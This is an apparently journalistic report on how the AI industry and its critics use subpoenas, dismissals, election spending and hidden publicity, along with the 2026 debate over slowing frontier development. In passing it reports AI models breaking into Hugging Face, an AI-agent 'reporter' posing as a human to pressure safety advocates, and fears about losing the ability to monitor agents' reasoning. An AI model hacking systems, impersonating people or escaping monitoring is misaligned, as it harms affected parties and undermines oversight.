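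No frontier developer seems to have sued a safety group on anything like this scale. The closest case came in 2023, when X, Musk's social network, which has since merged with his AI company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research into hate speech on the site. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 under California's anti-SLAPP law and concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.

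### OpenAI's former non-disparagement terms

Contracts give companies another kind of power over the people who work for them. A confidentiality agreement, which any company with valuable technology needs, forbids employees to reveal secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company at all, even on the basis of public information.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also forbade them to mention it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to shares. Within about a week, OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

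When Achiam criticised the subpoenas, he called the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms its "most significant crisis to date" and praised both Kokotajlo's courage and the company's quick correction. The terms had probably kept former staff quiet until then, since people who had signed could not tell the public why they were silent. A count of public complaints would therefore have underestimated how many former staff had complaints.

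Tobacco companies relied on similar contracts. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, had signed a confidentiality agreement. In 1995 the television network CBS held back an interview with him because its lawyers feared that the company would sue CBS for helping him break the agreement. This delayed the disclosure of what he knew about the company's handling of nicotine, which was a matter of public health. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand, but dropped the case as part of the industry's settlement talks with the states in 1997.

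### The October 2026 dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. By then, the three had published a letter to the company's board and safety committees, saying they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals was discouraging staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Korbak said he had been told he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behaviour open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety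 ahead of its short-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak also said he had repeatedly warned about losing the ability to monitor the reasoning of AI agents, according to dpa-AFX's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026).

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express printed the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The research leaders agreed with the letter that the whole industry needs to commit to keeping models monitorable, and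 said contracts with outside assessors were nearly final.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. An employee can break a real rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule sincerely and still frighten others who talk to outside evaluators. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed employees who were not critics for similar breaches, and what Korbak had permission to tell METR. OpenAI says that it keeps employment matters private, which protects the researchers as well as itself. But outsiders therefore cannot check its claim about the more serious breach, and they should give that claim little weight until somebody independent has seen the evidence. The researchers' account is incomplete too, since they are unlikely to volunteer whatever looks worst for them.

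OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Both had worked on safety. Aschenbrenner later said that the alleged leak was a document on preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after checking it for sensitive material. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. Safety researchers at OpenAI may well break the rules on sharing more often than their colleagues because their work involves more contact with outsiders. If so, a pattern of dismissals among them doesn't prove retaliation, but it is a reason to write clearer rules for such contact.

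### What whistleblower law covers

Traditional whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but an AI company can take serious risks without breaking any law. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms over risk-related concerns and to let staff raise those concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

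SB 53 has closed part of the gap since January 2026. It protects employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report breaches of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and employees who successfully sue over retaliation can recover legal fees.

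The law protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not mention journalists, posts on X or private evaluators. So it probably would not protect Korbak's messages to METR, even if OpenAI dismissed him because of them and he was right about the risks. It probably would not protect Jacob Coxon's public warning after he left Anthropic either.

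Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would create a federal right for employees and contractors to report dangers as well as violations. It focuses on reports to government and employers. That limit is reasonable because a general right to share documents with any outsider would protect someone who gave a model's design to a competitor. A narrower amendment could protect reports to evaluators the company has engaged, since it has already agreed to show them sensitive material.

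### Why researchers have more leverage

The best protection for many researchers is that other companies want to hire them. Meta has offered leading AI researchers pay packages of $100 million or more, according to a court filing described by Fortune (2026). The claim came from OpenAI, which was losing staff to Meta, but rivals clearly compete hard for researchers. Fortune (2026) also reported that three founding members of Thinking Machines, a competing laboratory, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Someone in that position can resign over a principle and expect another job within weeks.

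Employees can also put pressure on a company by acting together. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a military drone programme, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The OpenAI case is also a warning to safety critics, because the staff used their power to restore a chief executive the board no longer trusted.

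Outside critics have nothing comparable to withhold, since OpenAI would lose no research if Encode closed. This may help explain why the company dropped its non-disparagement terms within about a week but defended the subpoenas. The terms were also harder to defend, because they threatened to take back people's pay.

High pay can also discourage employees from speaking out. A researcher with millions of dollars in unvested shares gives up a great deal by resigning, and someone who hopes to work at another laboratory may not want a reputation for sharing documents. Employees' leverage also depends on their jobs. Companies compete hardest for people who make models more capable, and a safety specialist who slows a release is easier to do without. OpenAI evidently decided that it could manage without three such specialists. Dismissing a large share of the 1,300 laboratory employees who signed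 *Pacing the Frontier* would be much harder.

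## How do the industry's allies use election money and hidden publicity?

Subpoenas and dismissals mostly affect people who already deal with a company. To influence the legislators who write the rules, AI investors and executives have spent heavily on elections, using a method copied from the cryptocurrency industry. The method is legal, and both sides of the AI dispute now use parts of it. Some of the industry's allies have also paid for publicity that hid its sponsor, which is much harder to defend.

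### How Fairshake worked

Fairshake is a network of super PACs whose largest donors are the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It spent more than $133 million on the 2024 elections, a record for an industry group, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026). Marketplace's *The rise of the pro-AI PAC* (2025) reported a calculation by the watchdog Public Citizen that the crypto industry supplied nearly half of all corporate money in that election.

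The network first raises a very large sum and publicizes it. Super PACs must regularly report their funds, so any member of Congress can see how much the network might spend in their next race.

The next step in the strategy is to make an example of a few opponents. In 2024, crypto super PACs spent $40.1 million on the Ohio Senate race, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. Donald Trump won the state easily, so Brown might well have lost anyway, but the super PAC Fairshake claimed credit. A person familiar with the strategy told The New Yorker that even slight criticism of the industry would end a politician's career.

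As an invented example, suppose a legislator believes that sponsoring a bill carries a one in twenty chance of attracting $8 million in attack advertising, which would cut the chance of re-election from 80% to 60%. Sponsoring the bill then lowers the legislator's overall chance of re-election by one percentage point. A legislator who cares a great deal about the bill will accept that, but one who is only mildly interested may choose another subject. The method can be cheap because the network pays for one campaign and may influence hundreds of people who never become targets. It depends on those people believing the threat, so an expensive defeat weakens the network's influence as well as wasting its money.

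Most of the network's other gifts go to candidates who are likely to win. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, Molly White (2026) tracked spending by crypto and AI super PACs together. She found that 105 of the 171 contests they entered in 2026 were never in doubt, although those contests received less than a fifth of the money. Crypto groups spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats. White thinks such gifts buy or reward loyalty, and they also let a network boast about how often it wins.

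Finally, the advertisements seldom mention the industry, because a group that wants a favour from a future legislator only needs voters to like the candidate. Fairshake, for example, passed money to separate super PACs for each party, and these ran advertisements that did not mention crypto.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future set out to do the same for AI. Its two leaders are Josh Vlasto, who had been Fairshake's main spokesman, and Zac Moffatt, who runs the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. By June 2026 the network had about $100 million tied to Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Smaller donors included Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir. The network and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million (Axios'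 *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

Leading the Future supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission, which lets the same donors give opposite messages to different voters. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois Democratic primaries of March 2026, AI and crypto groups promised that their candidates would fight the Trump administration, while the groups only occasionally alluded to their own industries. A few months earlier, American Mission had told Texas Republicans that Chris Gober was a stalwart "Trump conservative". It mentioned technology investment and the race with China but not AI directly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

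Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, defended this approach in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), saying the group was trying to help a campaign instead of talking about its own issue all the time. Many interest groups do this, and the advertisements need not contain anything false. But a voter who sees "American Mission" on the screen can't tell who paid or why. The donors' names are in public filings, which few people read before voting.

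Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework for AI that protects consumers and keeps the American lead over China. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, has campaigned against state AI laws and urged Congress to adopt the White House's framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. This is an ordinary policy position that someone with no stake in AI could hold. People at Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, suspect that Leading the Future wants a national standard mainly to get rid of the state ones.

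### Does OpenAI control it?

OpenAI says it has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and has not funded or otherwise supported either. In June 2026 it repeated that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and added that it does not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations".

Obsolete explains why many people in Washington don't believe this. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, joined Brockman and an Andreessen Horowitz executive in early conversations about shaping industry-friendly policies. WIRED reported that Lehane had "helped set up" the network. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed, says Lehane also did much to create Fairshake while he worked for Coinbase. Lehane says he has no part in Leading the Future's daily decisions and has not given it feedback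 since its launch.

Brockman weakened the distinction between his money and the company's when he told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. In June, Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist. OpenAI again denied being one. Leamer may have meant Brockman, which would show that even an insider can easily confuse the two.

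OpenAI's leaders helped to start the network, and one of them is among its biggest donors. Leading the Future's filings do not support the claim that OpenAI itself funds the super PACs. Build American AI publishes no list of donors, so filings cannot show whether OpenAI funds it. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI gives the network instructions. An OpenAI employee who uses the pseudonym Roon says that the network and the company's policy staff have opposite views on some issues.

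Still, a congressional aide guessing what OpenAI wants will reasonably pay attention to what its president funds. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says congressional offices routinely attribute Leading the Future's positions to OpenAI. Both men could also have distanced themselves more clearly. Brockman eventually did so to some extent in September 2026, when he backed out of giving another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

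### The Alex Bores primary

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, which is so Democratic that the party's primary decides who wins the seat.

Bores was far from the favourite at the time. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the network had blundered by giving Bores publicity as the first target of a $100 million campaign. Bores told him that the industry sounded terrified. The attack also drew in Public First, founded by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart.

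Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, found that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Leading the Future spent about $8 million of this. Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These sums add up to slightly more than Sledge's total, perhaps because Public First's own accounts include costs that do not appear in the filings he used. On either total, Leading the Future spent less than two-fifths of the money, so $21.3 million greatly overstates what the industry spent to defeat Bores.

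Bores lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it would not be crazy to argue that the network should have backed Bores. Politico highlighted his remarks in an article that Encode reposted. In its statement that night, Leading the Future did not mention Bores and emphasised its support for "strong and smart guardrails".

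The network succeeded if its goal was to keep the author of a state AI law out of Congress, but it probably failed if it wanted a friendlier member for the district. Defeating an opponent can be enough to warn other legislators, whoever wins the seat. Legislators could also see from the $15 million spent on the other side that someone might pay to defend them. But Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that this was the only race up to then in which both AI camps had fought over the same seat, so most legislators who sponsor an AI bill could not count on such help.

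### The November 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats over the election cycle, by White's count on the eve of the results. About $50 million of this helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. The split is misleading about the super PACs' loyalties, because White counts an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats. The fight over Bores alone therefore accounts for more than $20 million of the Democratic total.

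The networks grew much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending. Five days before the November election, he found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises the data centre buildout. Another explanation is that primaries are cheaper to influence, since fewer people vote and many of them don't know the candidates. Leading the Future gave similar reasons, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

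The largest exception was South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on two other Republicans who lost, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so these results do not show that the money hurt the candidates.

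Both networks nevertheless claimed success. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 of them won, with two races still undecided, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Public First backed 17 candidates and 10 won. Its winning candidates included Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

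Win rates like these mostly measure how safe the chosen seats were. A network that supported 40 certain winners and eight candidates with even chances would expect 44 victories out of 48 even if its advertising had no effect. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The industry also spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won.

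By autumn, some Democrats were attacking candidates for receiving the industry's support. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and state governors' races in which candidates or their allies ran advertisements on holding technology companies to account. In one race, they attacked Buckhout for the AI super PAC's support. The project campaigns against the big technology companies and wanted Democrats to adopt this message, so its count may be too high, but the increase is large, since there were only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Legislators who fear a super PAC's attacks now also have to consider that its support could embarrass them.

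### Astroturfing

Astroturfing hides the sponsor altogether, unlike campaign advertisements, which at least carry the name of a super PAC. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. In 1985, after receiving a pile of letters that insurance companies had encouraged, Senator Lloyd Bentsen said a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf.

An astroturfing campaign can have sincere members. The National Smokers Alliance, which a public relations firm set up in 1993 with money from the cigarette maker Philip Morris, recruited large numbers of smokers who disliked smoking bans, but it was not candid about who had started it. A paid organiser does not by itself prove astroturfing, because a group can be open about who is behind it.

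The accusations against the industry's side have centred on Build American AI, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

### Influencers at $5,000 a video

The influencer campaign is the best-supported case. In spring 2026, marketing agencies offered creators sums such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's technological rise as a threat. They also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who specialises in influencers and politics, and she wrote about it for WIRED. A staff member at the agency SM4 said it was running the campaign for Build American AI to shift the public debate subtly. That is close to direct evidence, because someone doing the work named the client. OpenAI denied any affiliation with Build American AI, but that is not a denial that the campaign existed.

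Whether China is such a threat is a separate question, and a paid creator may sincerely believe it is. But viewers give an influencer's opinion more weight than an advertisement because they think it is the influencer's own. US election law does not generally require influencers to say that a political group has paid them, and it mostly does not cover a video about China that mentions no candidate. So a campaign like this can be legal and still mislead its audience, unless each creator says who is paying.

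### A reporter who did not exist

Early in 2026, someone calling himself Michael Chen, a reporter for the website The Wire by Acutus, began writing to critics of the industry. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes how he asked the group in February to respond to an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Later he emailed Calvin at Encode about an AI bill in Tennessee. He had already chosen a loaded headline and would accept only written answers. Calvin forwarded the message to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog that OpenAI had also subpoenaed.

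In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that Chen was an AI agent. An AI-detection tool classified 97% of the site's articles as wholly or partly machine-written. Such tools make mistakes, but Johnston found better evidence in the site's code, which contained fields for an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". The median article completed editorial review in 44 seconds. The site had published 94 articles since late December 2025. For one of them, it asked the clients of John Sherman, a safety advocate who had made a remark on his podcast about burning data centres, whether they would keep working with him.

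It is harder to say who was behind the site. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore describes Johnston's chain of connections. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and two came from Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus. Novus works for Targeted Victory, whose chief executive, Moffatt, co-leads Leading the Future. Landymore calls this "not a smoking gun", and he is right, because a consulting firm has many clients and any of them might want friendly articles.

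Leading the Future replied, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article." It said a third-party vendor appeared to have used the site without the network's knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. Nobody has shown that the network's leaders asked for fake reporters or knew about them. Johnston's headline, which called the network "OpenAI's super PAC" and said it appeared to be funding the site, went further than his evidence. The site published nothing new after the story broke, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

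A sponsor can hire a contractor partly to avoid knowing what the contractor does. Whether or not that happened here, a group that pays for publicity is responsible for checking how its contractors produce it. The site also harmed more than the people it wrote about, because small nonprofits now have a reason to distrust genuine reporters they have never met.

### "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer"

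One accusation concerns two accounts on X that appeared to be enemies. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "Jonathan Doomer", also known as John Doomer, claimed to have quit his job to warn the world about it. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link both accounts to Build American AI. A sockpuppet is a false identity used to pose as an independent person.

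The timing of the two accounts suggests a possible link to Build American AI. "Doomers are dumb" appeared in July 2025, ten days after the nonprofit filed its founding papers in Nevada. The account posted generic jokes until October, around the time the nonprofit began campaigning in public, and then switched to AI. "Jonathan Doomer" started posting about AI the same day, and the two accounts began arguing with each other.

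Two accounts that started posting about the same subject on the same day, and then kept engaging with each other, were probably run by one person or team. The dates are weaker evidence about who paid. Thousands of new accounts appear on X in any ten-day period, and October 2025 was a busy month in the AI dispute. An industry supporter working alone, or a contractor with several clients, could have produced the same pattern.

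Two weeks before the firebombing of Sam Altman's house, "Jonathan Doomer" responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Other posts compared Altman to an insect that wears its victims' bodies, and boasted of attempts to sabotage data centres' cooling systems. Lorenz and Johnston write that people associated with the super PAC later blamed the critics' rhetoric for the attack. If the attribution is right, an industry group was inventing the kind of extremist that its allies were condemning, which makes this case worse than the others. Such a serious charge should not be treated as proven without payment records or testimony from someone who ran the accounts.

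Johnston has also reported that pornographic bot accounts boosted posts by groups that Leading the Future supports. This is his weakest finding, because anyone can buy bots to promote anyone's posts, and some bots share popular material to look human. Johnston is also an interested party, since he runs a group that campaigns against OpenAI. His interest matters less for the website's code and the dates of the posts, which others could check, than for his conclusions from them.

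### The critics' money and publicity

By its own figures, Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, while Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent at least $54 million. Public First was therefore not as outmatched as its supporters sometimes suggest. Leading the Future had raised more, but it finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

| Network | What it wants | Spending on the 2026 elections | Donors the public can identify |
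|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Lighter rules for crypto | $166 million | Donors to its super PACs |
| Leading the Future | One national AI law with light rules | At least $54 million | Donors to its super PACs, but not to Build American AI |
| Public First | Stricter AI rules | More than $63 million | Anthropic and direct donors to its super PACs, but not others who gave through its nonprofit |
| Guardrails Alliance | Strict AI safety rules and workers' rights | More than $2.3 million | Donors to its super PAC |

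These totals are larger than White's $79 million for all AI super PACs, probably because she counts only reported spending on particular federal races. They also leave out most of what technology executives gave to politics. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans $50 million. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections. Critics of AI are therefore right that their opponents have more money, except in the races where the two specialist networks competed.

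Public First is less transparent than its rival in one important respect, because its nonprofit, Public First Action, has passed money from unnamed donors to its super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* puts the minimum at $5.5 million, the amount the nonprofit had sent to the super PACs. Anthropic had given the nonprofit $20 million on condition that none of it went to influencing federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whose names are secret. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had sent nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs in a single reporting period.

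Anthropic's condition achieves less than it seems to. If a nonprofit has $20 million that it cannot spend on elections and $5.5 million that it can, it can use the restricted money for staff, polling and general advertising and spend all of the $5.5 million on candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later reported that the nonprofit's income was $80 million and that half of it came from Anthropic, twice the company's first gift. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the network.

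Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard, but Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top issue. Leading the Future has not funded its super PACs through a nonprofit, but its record has flaws too. Build American AI's donors are secret, and the AI company Perplexity, a government contractor that may not legally spend on federal elections, gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity.

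Public First used the same vague advertising as its opponents. The two networks' ads supported Val Hoyle, a Democrat in Oregon, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican in Utah. The ads presented Hoyle as standing up to drug companies and Maloy as having Trump's praise, and neither message mentioned AI. A safety advocate might reply that everyone has to work within the existing rules, but a crypto lobbyist would make the same argument.

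Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with support from technology workers, and the group copied the practice of punishing opponents. It had less than $400,000 in July, but by November it had spent more than $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, and Flint in Montana. Both lost, and the group will probably cite their defeats to other candidates. But two defeats in a year when many Republicans lost are weak evidence of the group's power, as Brown's defeat was of Fairshake's.

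Safety critics have also been accused of astroturfing through Humans First, a group with an "America First" image that organised a national day of protest against data centres. The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot* repeats the newsletter's earlier claim that effective altruists in San Francisco conceived and funded the group, gave it conservative leaders and still control it. The Dossier's writer is a partisan defending his own story. But he says the New Republic columnist who answered him conceded that effective altruists had fostered the group to engage conservatives. By his account, she maintained that they had then handed it over, and she saw the effort as coalition-building.

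If he reports her fairly, the two agree about who started Humans First and disagree about who runs it now. He is right that a group that outsiders built and then handed over did not arise spontaneously. He also accepts that much conservative scepticism about AI is genuine, so he cannot mean that the group's supporters hold fake opinions. Whether Humans First deserves the same description as the National Smokers Alliance depends on what it told recruits and journalists about its founders, and on whether those founders still make its decisions. If it wanted to end the argument, Humans First could publish the names of its early donors and board members.

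Critics also pay for videos. The Center for AI Safety has paid video makers, and the Future of Life Institute has publicly offered grants to people who make videos about AI risk. Supporting a creator who already covers a subject is somewhat different from paying $5,000 to one who doesn't, but in both cases the money can influence what the creator says later. Viewers need to know when a safety group has paid for a video about human extinction, just as they need to know when Build American AI has paid for one about Chinese AI.

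## How does AI differ from industries that denied the danger?

Cigarette makers disputed the link between smoking and cancer for decades, partly through their own research committee. Several leaders of AI companies say publicly that their product could cause a catastrophe, and in 2026 some of them asked for limits on it. Critics therefore can't easily accuse them of denial, but may suspect that the companies expect to profit from the limits.

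### The pacing letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody has the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

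In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi pointed out that the letter asks for preparations for a slowdown, not for one to begin. The modest wording made it easier to sign. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Dario Amodei, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories are a minority of the companies' staff. Their signatures show that many senior insiders think a slowdown may become necessary, but not how many want one now.

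OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Sam Altman said in a podcast interview the same day that companies may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against what the models can do.

### Amodei's essay and its opponents

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called outright for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI (recursive self-improvement). He also thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast deserves attention because he can see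 unreleased models, but outsiders can't see them and so can't check it.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

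He also wrote that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable but also convenient, because Anthropic has since grown from a small competitor into one of the two leading developers.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to give evaluators similar access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and that Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns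 without asking rivals to do the same. The researcher David Krueger told the newspaper that regulation was not enough and called for an indefinite moratorium. Amodei also rejects a moratorium, so he agrees with the strictest critics much more about the danger than about the remedy.

The most prominent people denying AI's dangers in 2026 were the developers' suppliers, investors and political allies, not the heads of the leading laboratories. President Trump dismissed the proposal, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. Vice President Vance said the companies' request felt like a "Trojan horse". In Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), he tells developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Jensen Huang,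 whose company Nvidia sells the developers their chips, called the warnings "made up", according to Dossier.

### The regulatory capture charge

David Sacks, the venture capitalist and former White House adviser, complained on a podcast in May 2025 that Anthropic turned legitimate concerns into sensational headlines. Five months later he accused the company of regulatory capture. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and attributed the idea to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a friendly account, collects these remarks.

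The economic logic is sound. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that an audit costs a large company about as much as a small one. If hosting evaluators cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. A rule that covered both would protect the larger company from competition with the smaller one.

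Townhall's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in its 40 years. But the board controlled routes and fares. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, ending those controls while keeping safety certification, and new airlines soon entered the market. Safety rules can keep competitors out, especially if approval is slow, but they don't always.

California's SB 53 is the best test of the charge against Anthropic, because the company had to take a position on an actual bill. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, while saying it would prefer a federal law. Because of its revenue threshold, the bill did little to keep small competitors out. It also added little to Anthropic's costs. The company said the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, so the bill mostly imposed Anthropic's existing costs on any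 large competitor that was less careful. This gave Anthropic a fairly innocent commercial advantage, and the public may benefit too.

Anthropic has also not always wanted the stricter version of a rule. In 2024 it asked California to weaken the enforcement of SB 1047, which a company using fear to obtain the heaviest possible regulation would not have done.

OpenAI's record fits the theory even less well. In its letter on SB 53, the company asked California to accept federal safety agreements that were voluntary, so a company could have satisfied a binding law by signing one. The final act has a much narrower provision that lets the state accept a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules. Altman suggested licensing powerful models when he testified to the Senate in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".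 Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act.

Critics on the left therefore make nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's. In Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, says technology companies fought regulation for years and then asked governments for help against the dangers they had created. Branch was responding to a letter from dozens of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for public spending on defences against AI cyberattacks, though his complaint fits OpenAI better than Anthropic.

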